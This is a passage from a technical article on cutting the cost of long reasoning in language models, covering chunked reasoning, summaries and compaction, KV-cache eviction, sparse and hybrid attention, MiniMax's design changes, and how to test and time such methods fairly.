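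However, the model has to predict which facts it will need and restate them before they fade from its state. In the Kimi Linear model, fewer than 1% of the rows keep more than 37% of an entry for 5,000 tokens. A proof may return to an assumption that looked unimportant 40,000 tokens earlier, and an agent may need the exact name of a function from a file it read at the start. If the model restates a digit incorrectly, the error carries into every later step. Lufkin and colleagues add that new text keeps supplying useful information, so a state of any fixed size eventually fills up. Their evidence comes mainly from fiction, which may require more varied recall than a mathematical argument.

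The success of hybrids is compatible with both views, because their dense layers can look up whatever the fixed states have lost. It suggests that most layers can do without exact recall. Some layers may still need it, since among the small Kimi models, the hybrid with 15 KDA layers for each dense one had worse perplexity than the all-dense model. But perplexity averages over all kinds of text, and a model could predict ordinary sentences slightly less well and still solve the same problems.

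## Reducing what the chain has to look back on

A model that restates its intermediate results can do without much of its earlier reasoning. Software can therefore delete or summarise old reasoning, without any change to the architecture, so that dense attention has fewer tokens to compare. The remaining text does the same job as a fixed-size state inside the network, except that people can read it.

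### Delethink

In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues introduced Delethink, a method in which the model reasons in chunks and loses most of its earlier text after each one. With the paper's main settings, it works like this:

1. The model reads the question and reasons for up to 8,000 tokens.
2. If it hasn't reached an answer, the software clears the context and the KV cache.
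3. The software builds a new prompt from the question, the first 100 tokens of the reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4,000 tokens.
4. The model reads this prompt, writes up to 4,000 more tokens and returns to step 2.

Five chunks allow 8,000 + 4 × 4,000 = 24,000 tokens of reasoning, while the context never holds much more than 8,000. The paper's title refers to Markov processes, in which the next step depends only on the current state. Here, the state is the question plus the carried-over text.

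Let C be the chunk size and m the carry-over. Each chunk after the first rereads m tokens and writes C − m new ones, which takes about C²/2 comparisons per head. A chain of g tokens needs about g/(C − m) chunks, so the total is

gC² / (2(C − m)).

This grows linearly with g. When the carry-over is half a chunk, it simplifies to gC, compared with g²/2 for an ordinary chain.

A 100,000-token chain takes 24 chunks. While writing, the model has about 5,800 tokens of context on average instead of 50,000, so attention needs 8.6 times fewer comparisons. The model also has to reread the carry-over 23 times, which lowers the overall reduction to a factor of 6.5.

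Rereading also sends 92,000 tokens through the model's weights a second time, which can cancel the saving. The table gives the total FLOPs for 100,000 tokens and the chain length beyond which Delethink needs fewer FLOPs than an ordinary chain. With these settings, that length is twice the crossover length plus one chunk.

| Model | Ordinary chain | Delethink | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|
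| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | 116,000 tokens |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 37,000 tokens |

GPU time falls much more, because memory usually limits decoding. On a Rubin GPU whose memory is always full, an ordinary 100,000-token chain from Llama 3.1 70B takes about 167 seconds of GPU time. With Delethink, decoding takes about 20 seconds. Rereading, which works like prefill, adds 3 or 4 seconds at the chip's peak speed.

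Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output, on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They compared Delethink with ordinary reinforcement learning, both with a limit of 24,000 tokens. Delethink scored higher on three maths competitions, and matched or slightly beat ordinary training on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench. Ordinary training with a limit of 8,000 tokens scored 5.5% lower than Delethink, so the later chunks contributed to Delethink's result.

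At this length, Delethink shortened a training step only from 249 to 215 seconds. The saving should be much larger for long chains. For chains averaging 96,000 tokens (94,000 elsewhere in the paper), the researchers estimate that training would take 7 H100-months with Delethink and 27 without it, where one H100-month is one H100 GPU running for a month. They based this estimate on the timing of single steps because they couldn't afford the full run without Delethink. They trained the Delethink model for 150 more steps with a limit of 96,000 tokens, and it reached 49% on AIME 2024 with chains averaging 36,000 tokens.

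The evidence on larger models comes from tests without Delethink training. With 16,000-token chunks, gpt-oss-120b solved 161 GPQA-Diamond problems, compared with 159 in an ordinary chain. Qwen3-30B-A3B solved 138 either way. Both models did worse with 8,000-token chunks.

The best number of tokens to carry over also depends on the model. The R1-Distill models were about equally accurate with anything from 1,000 to 7,000 carried tokens in an 8,000-token chunk, but Qwen3-30B-A3B did better with more. Where 1,000 tokens are enough, the model rereads about 13,000 tokens over a 100,000-token chain instead of 92,000, and Delethink's extra work nearly disappears.

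### Summaries between rounds

InftyThink, another method from 2025, carries over a summary instead of the last stretch of raw text. In each round, the model reads the question and the latest summary, reasons further, and writes either a new summary or the final answer. The model decides when to summarise. Its training data consists of existing chains cut into pieces, with summaries written by another model. Training on these examples taught the model the format, but gave it no signal about whether a summary led to a correct answer.

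*InftyThink+* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added that signal through reinforcement learning. If the final answer is correct, every round that led to it gets the reward, including the early summaries. Each round has about 6,000 tokens of reasoning and a summary of up to 1,000. A 100,000-token chain then needs about a tenth of the usual comparisons, but the model has to run about 32,000 extra tokens through its weights because it writes each summary and reads it again.

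The table averages the results over MATH500 (a set of 500 maths problems), AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, all after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Tokens | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Ordinary chain | 47.3% | 14,450 | 149 s |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Summaries | 54.0% | 20,020 | 100 s |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Summaries, with a reward for fewer rounds | 50.6% | 10,660 | 48 s |
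| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary chain | 57.1% | 13,630 | 535 s |
| Qwen3-4B | Summaries | 58.7% | 15,690 | 265 s |
| Qwen3-4B | Summaries, with a reward for fewer rounds | 56.7% | 10,320 | 155 s |

With summaries, both models wrote more tokens in less time. Accuracy rose 6.7 points for the smaller model but only 1.6 for the larger one, so the gain may not carry over to strong models.

The models learned to write summaries that suited their own reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, replacing the small model's summaries with ones from a larger model raised its AIME 2024 score from 29.5% to 32.4%. After reinforcement learning, the same replacement lowered the score from 50.9% to 48.4%.

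Yan and colleagues also report higher AIME scores than Delethink with the same starting model and reinforcement learning data. However, they first fine-tuned their model on 114,000 worked examples, a stage Delethink doesn't need, so some of the lead may come from the extra training.

### Compaction in agents

Agents use the same idea under the name compaction. When the history reaches a set length, a model summarises it, and the agent continues from the instructions and the summary. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Cursor's Composer among the models that use compaction.

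Compaction saves the most in long sessions, because the user pays for the agent's whole history at every call. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls to Claude Fable 5.2 and each adds 1,000 tokens. Without compaction, the history averages 500,000 tokens and the cache reads cost $100. If the agent replaces the history with a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 200,000 tokens, the cache reads cost about $20, and writing and rereading the five summaries costs about $3.

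The quality of the notes matters a great deal. *MEMENTO* (November 2026) trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B to write notes while answering questions about whole books. With at most 20,000 tokens in the context, its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 67.8%. That nearly matched an agent using GLM-5.3, a model roughly 100 times larger, at a ninth of the cost. But the questions had short answers, and nobody has tested whether the skill transfers to work such as programming. Muennighoff and colleagues caution that models struggle to preserve important information through many rounds of summarising.

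### Deleting tokens from the cache

The software can also delete individual keys and values while the model is still reasoning, which is called eviction. Unlike most sparse attention, eviction stops the cache from growing, but later steps can't access a deleted entry without recomputing or retrieving it (*KV-Rescue*, 2026).

Muennighoff and colleagues tested a simple rule they call Prefix Sliding, which keeps the prompt and the last few thousand tokens. The recent entries stay in the cache as the window moves, so the model doesn't have to reread anything. Without retraining, Qwen3-1.7B matched dense attention's accuracy while running three times as fast. Prefix Sliding also did better than restarting from the last tokens or from a summary. But those restarts carried over only 256 tokens, so the test is weak evidence about Delethink, which carries over 4,000.

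Other methods try to predict which tokens the model will need. *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity* (2025) found "milestone" tokens that the model uses for a while and then stops using, like lemmas in a proof. Its algorithm, RaaS, keeps each milestone only while the model is using it.

*ThinKV* divides the chain into segments of 128 tokens and classifies each as reasoning, execution or transition by how concentrated the attention weights are. At each transition, it cuts earlier segments down further, first to 64 tokens and then to 32, 16, 8 and finally 4. Deleting segments completely disrupted the model's reasoning and sent it into an endless loop.

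The paper describes ThinKV's accuracy as near-lossless, but some losses are noticeable. The next table compares the full cache with a 1,024-token ThinKV cache stored at about 3.5 bits per number.

| Model | Test | Full cache | ThinKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME | 53.3% | 50.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench | 47.9% | 45.8% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 73.3% | 70.3% |
| QwQ-32B | LiveCodeBench | 55.5% | 50.5% |

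With ThinKV and a cache of 2,048 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model kept its full accuracy, and an A100 GPU produced 15.8 times as many tokens per second. Nearly all of that gain came from serving 290 requests at once instead of 13. When another model was tested on eight requests at once with and without ThinKV, it was only about 1.5 times as fast with it.

In *Random Attention*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether predicting which tokens will be needed helps at all. They kept the whole prompt and deleted other tokens at random, separately for each set of keys and values. Across three models and five tests, random deletion was significantly better than the competing methods in 31 of 60 comparisons and significantly worse in one. Protecting the prompt was essential. With random deletion, Qwen3-4B scored 87.4% on MATH500 when the prompt was protected and 45.9% when it wasn't.

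The researchers attribute this to the question appearing only once, while the model keeps restating the results it is using. Each layer also stores several copies of a token, one for each set of keys and values. When the researchers planted a fact in a chain and kept it in only one of Qwen3-4B's eight sets, the model recalled it in at most 3% of trials. It recalled the fact in 60% of trials with two sets and 99% with all eight.

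Even so, deleting about three quarters of the cache lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 71.5% to 66.4% on AIME and from 95.0% to 89.1% on MATH500. TriAttention, the best competing method, lowered accuracy about as much. The loss depends strongly on how many tokens the cache can hold. Mao and colleagues, who developed TriAttention, report that Qwen3-8B scored 32.9% on AIME 2025 with a cache of 2,048 tokens, but 40.8% with 3,072, the same as with a full cache.

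An April paper, also called *MEMENTO* (2026), combines summaries with eviction. The model ends each block of reasoning with a short summary, and the software then hides the block but keeps the summary's keys and values. The model computed these keys and values while it could still read the block, so they contain information that isn't in the summary's text. Accuracy fell by 15 points without that information. When it was kept, Qwen3-32B lost 3.5 points on average and its peak cache shrank by a factor of two to three. *AbridgeKV* (2026) stores each block in the cache entries of learned "pause" tokens instead of a written summary.

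### Getting the memory back

Deleting tokens from the cache doesn't always free memory. Serving software such as vLLM allocates the cache in blocks of about 16 tokens and can free a block only when it is empty. In an example from Mao and colleagues, 16,000 tokens fill about 1,000 blocks, and the software deletes 14,400 of them. If the remaining 1,600 tokens are at random positions, about 81% of the blocks still hold at least one, so deleting 90% of the tokens frees only about 19% of the memory.

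The software can fix this by moving the surviving tokens together. It can slide them all forward, which preserves their order, or move the newest tokens into the gaps, which takes far fewer copies but scrambles the order. Moving tokens can be slow. In ThinKV's tests, an older method called R-KV spent about a third of each layer's time deleting and moving entries. ThinKV instead marks the slots of deleted tokens as free and writes new tokens into them. This works because the order of entries in memory doesn't change the result of attention.

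Choosing what to delete also takes time, and on a busy server one request can hold up the rest. Wang and colleagues served 128 requests in vLLM, which paused the whole batch whenever it compressed one of the caches. Qwen3-32B on one H200 generated 346 tokens per second with the full cache, 700 with TriAttention and 923 with random deletion. Random deletion was faster than TriAttention because it doesn't score any tokens.

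### Training for shorter chains

Developers can also train a model to write less. The risk is that the model stops before it has solved the problem.

Yan and colleagues' reward for fewer rounds shows the trade-off. A wrong answer earns nothing, so the model can't gain by giving up early. A correct answer after r rounds, out of a maximum of five, earns

1 − ((r − 1)/5)².

One round earns a reward of 1, two earn 0.96, three earn 0.84, four earn 0.64 and five earn 0.36. Compared with summaries alone, this reward cut tokens by 47% and accuracy by 3.4 points for R1-Distill 1.5B, and tokens by 34% and accuracy by 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B. The smaller model was still more accurate than with an ordinary chain, and it wrote about a quarter fewer tokens.

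A steeper penalty on extra rounds can ruin the training. With the formula above, going from three rounds to two raises the average reward if the model loses fewer than one in eight of its correct answers. If the reward instead falls by 0.2 for every extra round, the same cut raises the average reward even when the model loses nearly a quarter of them. Yan and colleagues tried this version, and accuracy collapsed near the end of training on all three maths tests. The number of rounds had fallen too quickly, and the model was answering before it had reasoned enough.

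Another approach allows long chains during only part of training. Aghajohari and colleagues cite a finding that this lowers the model's final performance.

### When the model needs what it has lost

Delethink fails if the model doesn't restate an important result before the software clears the context. Aghajohari and colleagues tested this with crosswords, where the model has to remember every word it has filled in. Without Delethink training, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B-A3B did about as well as usual on 7 × 7 puzzles but worse on 14 × 14 ones. The researchers suggest that the working notes may be too long for the carry-over. The finished grid has only 196 squares and would easily fit, so the models may not have copied their answers forward. Training might fix that, but it can't help when the necessary results are longer than the carry-over.

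Eviction has a similar weakness with facts that appear only once. Wang and colleagues stated a passcode early in a chain and asked for it after 57 rounds of deletion. The model never recalled it with random deletion, recalled it in 1.6% of trials with TriAttention, and in 84% with R-KV, probably because R-KV tends to keep tokens that are unlike the rest. Yet R-KV was less accurate than the other two methods on most of the ordinary reasoning tests, so a method that works well for maths may be a bad choice for an agent that has to remember a file name.

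Past attention is also an unreliable guide to what the model will need. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026), a survey of compression methods, notes that tokens with little attention so far may become critical later. Lufkin and colleagues likewise found that nearly every token in a long text matters to some later query. *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that deleting the few tokens whose value vectors contain unusually large numbers sent models into repetitive loops.

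Agents can partly recover from such losses by reopening a file, as long as the summary still includes its name. A model that loses a result from its own reasoning has to derive it again, and it may not detect that the result is missing.

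## Testing whether the cheaper model still reasons as well

A model's output usually doesn't show that the model has lost a fact, so a developer who switches to attention that needs less compute has to test for such losses. Choosing the right tests is hard. MiniMax, which has changed its attention design several times since 2025, once relied on benchmarks that did not reveal a serious weakness.

### MiniMax's changes of course

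MiniMax started with linear attention. *MiniMax-01* (2025) compared several hybrid models with one billion parameters, and the best used lightning attention, a form of linear attention. The company kept this design for M1, in which seven of every eight layers use linear attention. According to *MiniMax-M1*, the model's full reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, which cost $534,700 to rent.

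M2, released in October 2025, went back to dense attention in all 62 layers. It has 9.8 billion active parameters and 48 query heads per layer. If each head has 128 entries, attention takes as much arithmetic as the weights once the context reaches about 13,000 tokens, so MiniMax accepted heavy computation for long chains of reasoning.

*Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Sun, the head of M2's pre-training, explains why the model uses full attention. The team's first large hybrid looked as good as full attention on MMLU, BBH, MATH and LongBench. At a larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, which combines several facts from different places. The team built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but nobody knew whether the test would still predict real performance in an even larger model. Linear attention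 also posed software problems because it was more sensitive to low-precision numbers and worked less well with stored prompts and speculative decoding.

Sun gives no scores for the linear hybrid's deficits. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) does compare dense attention with an alternative, but that alternative is a hybrid with sliding windows:

| Test | Dense | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
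| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB (translation using reference material in the prompt) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench telecom (customer service) | 32.5 | 21.0 |
| τ²-Bench retail (customer service) | 62.3 | 67.5 |

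In mid-2026, MiniMax introduced sparse attention with learned selection in M3. It reported that this matched dense attention on "the vast majority of capabilities". According to MiniMax, M4, released in December 2026, uses a revised version in all 68 attention layers.

This history is good evidence that short benchmarks can miss a serious loss. It is weak evidence against linear attention in general, because the models also differ in size, data and training, and Kimi K3 later did well on long documents with a linear hybrid. Within days, tscholak (2025), whose team was building hybrids, objected in *Trouble in LA LA Land* to the popular conclusion that MiniMax had shown efficient attention to be dead. Sun had written that the company was still working on efficient attention and expected its benefits to grow as texts got longer.

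### A test plan

The tests below run from cheap to expensive, so a developer can reject a bad design early.

The plan starts with a dense baseline model of the same size as the sparse model, trained on the same data and number of tokens. Kubicek and colleagues trained five versions of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, with the attention method under test in every fourth layer. Each sparse version attended to about 2,560 tokens per query.

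| Attention | Loss at 128,000 tokens | ARC-Challenge | FDA | RULER, 4,000 tokens | RULER, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.085 | 30.0 | 79.3 | 53.9 | 34.7 |
| Groups of similar keys | 1.085 | 30.8 | 79.2 | 52.2 | 32.2 |
| Blocks, searched as a tree | 1.100 | 28.7 | 78.6 | 56.2 | 14.6 |
| Blocks, all scored | 1.117 | 30.1 | 72.2 | 39.4 | 19.2 |
| Sliding window | 1.154 | 31.4 | 69.6 | 26.7 | 3.0 |

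While the training texts were 4,000 tokens long, all five losses stayed within 0.004 of each other, because 2,560 tokens cover most of such a text. A failure at this stage is a gap in loss that opens only on longer texts. Even a small gap can matter. The tree search over blocks had a loss only 0.015 above the dense model's, but it scored less than half as high on RULER at 128,000 tokens. The sliding window scored best on ARC-Challenge, a set of short science questions, so such questions are useless for this purpose.

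The next test is single-fact retrieval, which a model fails if it can't find a planted fact or finds it only near the start or end of the text. The FDA column is a test of this kind, in which the model looks up facts in documents. The sliding window scored about ten points below dense attention on it. The tree search almost matched dense attention but then did badly on RULER at 128,000 tokens. Passing a retrieval test is therefore necessary but proves little, and the same applies to SubQ's 98% at 12 million tokens. The planted fact should be as far back in the text as facts can be in real use.

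Tests of multi-step retrieval, such as RULER, require the model to follow a chain of variables or find the most common words. When a cheaper model fails, its score typically holds up on short texts but falls on long ones. MiniMax's sliding-window hybrid matched dense attention at finding common words at 32,000 tokens but fell 18 points behind at 128,000. Developers should check each task separately, because gains on some tasks can cancel out losses on others. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, the converted sparse model of Lai and colleagues averaged 0.12 points higher than the dense model, but it did worse on three of the four groups of tasks.

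A sparse model can also outscore a dense one. On PaperTrail, a test by Kubicek and colleagues in which the model connects invented facts spread over many scientific papers, dense attention in Qwen-3.8-27B scored 19.8 at 10 million tokens and their sparse method scored 29.1. To reach that length, they had to stretch the model's position encoding by a factor of 42. This put the dense baseline far outside its normal range, so the result is little evidence of how the two designs compare within that range.

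Long-output maths and coding problems test whether a model can build on its own earlier text, which retrieval tests leave out. A weakened model may give wrong answers, repeat itself until it reaches the output limit, or solve the same problems with longer chains of reasoning. If new attention cuts the time per token by 20% but makes chains 30% longer, each answer takes 4% more time, so developers should record chain length as well as accuracy. The clearest example of failure is the tree search by Lufkin and colleagues, which scored less than half as high as dense attention on the 2026 AIME when each level kept too little of the attention weight. Kubicek and colleagues' method caused no measurable change in accuracy or chain length on reasoning problems with a limit of 163,840 output tokens.

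Small losses are hard to detect on these tests. MiniMax's tie at 86.7% on AIME 2025 corresponds to 26 of 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. If two models each solve about half of their problems, each needs about 5,000 independent answers before a two-point difference is twice its standard error. At 30,000 tokens per answer, that is 150 million tokens per model. Comparing both models on the same problems somewhat reduces the number of answers needed.

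Agent tasks are the last and most expensive test. A failing agent may repeat a command it has already run, ignore an early instruction or get a file name wrong. MiniMax's hybrid scored 11.5 points lower than the dense model on τ²-Bench telecom. The scores correspond to 24 successes in 114 tasks for the hybrid and 37 for the dense model, a gap of about two standard errors. The gap on SWE-bench Verified is only about 1.4 standard errors if each model tried the 500 problems once. The hybrid also did better on two of the seven agent tests, so the long-text results in the table are stronger evidence than the agent scores. Sorting agent runs by the length of their history would give a clearer test, since a loss caused by attention should grow with length.

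### Converting a model and training from scratch

MiniMax made its sliding-window hybrids by converting a dense model. It tried several arrangements and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens, but the hybrids still did worse on long texts. Sun attributes this to attention heads that learn early in training to search the whole text. Retrieval heads copy a fact from far back, and induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and predict what followed it. Later training hardly changes these heads, so they stop working properly when a window cuts off the text they search.

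A developer could keep dense attention where such heads are, but Sun found it nearly impossible to identify them all by hand. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes the simpler problem of choosing which layers stay dense. Even this allows about 53 trillion combinations when 15 of 60 layers are kept, so a conversion may fail just because the layers were chosen poorly.

Learned selection is easier to add after training, probably because the model can still attend to every earlier token. But Lai and colleagues trained one sparse model from scratch and converted another, and the two gave different results.

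| Test | Dense | Sparse from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 8,000 tokens | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| VisualWebBench (web pages) | 55.6 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| EgoSchema (video) | 29.6 | 37.6 | 25.8 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.7 |

A model trained with selection almost from the start can adapt its other parts to it, while a converted model keeps patterns it learned with dense attention. So a design that fails in a converted model may still work when trained from scratch. Another design might work only after conversion, because the dense stage may have formed attention heads that sparse training wouldn't.

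### When sampling and training select different tokens

Reinforcement learning usually involves two programs that run the same model. A fast serving program writes the chains, and a training program then recomputes the probability of each token and adjusts the weights. The training program compares the two probabilities as a ratio:

r = probability in training / probability in sampling

If the weights haven't changed, r should be 1, but the serving and training programs may round numbers differently or add them in a different order. If the serving program gave a token a probability of 0.9 and the training program computes 0.6, r is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, and the update treats the difference as a change in the model.

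Sparse attention can turn a tiny rounding error into a large difference in output. An error of 0.001 in a score changes a token's weight by about 0.1% in dense attention, but in sparse attention it can change which tokens are selected. In the three-token example from the first section, suppose attention reads two tokens, and the indexer gives tokens 2 and 3 nearly the same score. The output is (8.04, 1.96) if the serving program selects tokens 1 and 2, and (9.46, 0.54) if the training program selects tokens 1 and 3. The training program then adjusts the model's weights for a calculation different from the one that produced the reasoning chain.

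Small differences also compound over a long chain. If the training program's probabilities are 0.1% too low on average, the ratio for a whole chain of 30,000 tokens is about 10⁻¹³. M1's training algorithm, CISPO, uses a ratio for each token and limits how extreme that ratio can be. This keeps a few bad ratios from dominating an update, but doesn't make the two programs select the same tokens.

M1 had serious precision problems during reinforcement learning, which Sun gives as an example of trouble that appears only at scale. Selection didn't cause them, because linear attention has no selection step, but they show that a model can pass its pre-training tests and still be hard to train further. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that gives bit-for-bit identical results in training and inference. When the weights are also the same, so are the selections.

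Another solution would be to save the serving program's selections and reuse them in training. DeepSeek-V3.2 selects 2,048 tokens in each of 61 layers, so storing the selections for a 30,000-token chain would take about 15 GB at four bytes per entry. The model tested by Lai and colleagues selects 16 blocks for each of four groups in 41 layers, so a chain of the same length would take only about 160 MB at two bytes per entry.

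Lai and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. MiniMax provided some of the missing evidence with M4, spending the equivalent of 20% of the model's pre-training compute on reinforcement learning with sparse attention in every layer. The mismatch is therefore manageable, although a dense model might have learned more from the same chains. Before a long run, a developer can pass the same chains through both programs and check that r stays close to 1 and the selections agree.

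### Measuring speed fairly

Prefill and decode need separate measurements, because they usually have different limits. Decode measurements also need a realistic batch size. In the earlier example of Llama 3.1 70B with 100,000 tokens per user, removing all cache reads would make decoding at most 1.23 times as fast for a single user and at most 1.93 times as fast for the four users who fit on one Rubin GPU. LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026) points out that most sparse methods keep the whole cache in GPU memory, so a larger batch may not fit.

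The dense baseline should run the best available program for its chip. FlashAttention-2, for instance, is slow on an H100, so using it as the baseline there exaggerates a new method's advantage. Some methods also speed up an existing dense model without retraining. NVIDIA reports that skipping blocks with negligible attention weight makes prefill up to 1.4 times as fast for Llama 3.3 70B at 128,000 tokens. A new architecture has to provide a larger speedup than these methods to justify training it.

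MiniMax's published speedups depend on the baseline. At one million tokens, Lai and colleagues measured speedups of 14.2 times in prefill and 7.6 times in decode over dense attention with the same heads. MiniMax reports 9 and 15 times for M3, but compares it with M2, a different model. M2 stores eight sets of keys and values per layer, twice as many as Lai and colleagues' dense baseline, which may explain why the decode speedup is twice as high. M2 also supports only 192,000 tokens, so nobody would have used it at one million.

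A large speedup in attention can shrink to almost nothing in the whole model. If attention takes a share f of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole model becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. In Kubicek and colleagues' tests on H200 GPUs, one attention layer of Qwen-3.8-27B decoded 42.5 times as fast at 10 million tokens, but the whole model decoded only 2.9 times as fast. By the formula, attention took about two thirds of the original time, so even attention that took no time would have given a factor of only 3. (They timed the layer on one GPU and the model on eight, so the share is approximate.)

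At one million tokens, little of the gain is left. Suppose a user sends a prompt of that length and the model writes 30,000 tokens of reasoning:

| Hardware and method | Prefill | Decode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200, dense | 65 s | 273 s | 338 s |
| H200, sparse | 43 s | 273 s | 316 s |
| B300, dense | 32 s | 180 s | 212 s |
| B300, sparse | 33 s | 247 s | 280 s |

The sparse method is 7% faster on the H200s but takes about a third longer on the newer B300s. These times are for one request at a time. Larger batches would probably favour the sparse method more, because the server would spend a larger share of each step reading caches.

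### Choosing a remedy

The length in the table includes the prompt, the history and the reasoning. A low tolerance means one missed fact can spoil the result. The boundaries are approximate, and a model's own crossover length and cache size should take priority.

| Length in use | Workload | Tolerance for missed facts | Remedy to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 tokens | Any | Any | Dense attention with an efficient program |
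| 10,000 to 100,000 | Maths or code with an existing model | Low | Dense attention with a lower-precision cache |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Reasoning that restates its results | Medium | Reasoning in chunks, or eviction that protects the prompt |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Agents that depend on details in code or documents | Low | Learned sparse attention that keeps every token |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Agents that can reopen their files | Medium | Compaction |
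| 100,000 to 1 million | Many users and little memory for each | Medium | A hybrid with fixed-size states, or merged cache entries |
| Over 1 million | Searching large collections | Medium | Sparse attention with a grouped index |
| Over 1 million | Searching large collections | Low | Splitting the text and checking each part separately |
| Any | Counting, or comparing all pairs | Low | A program that the model writes and runs |
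| Any | Tasks that need only recent text | High | A sliding window that also keeps the prompt |
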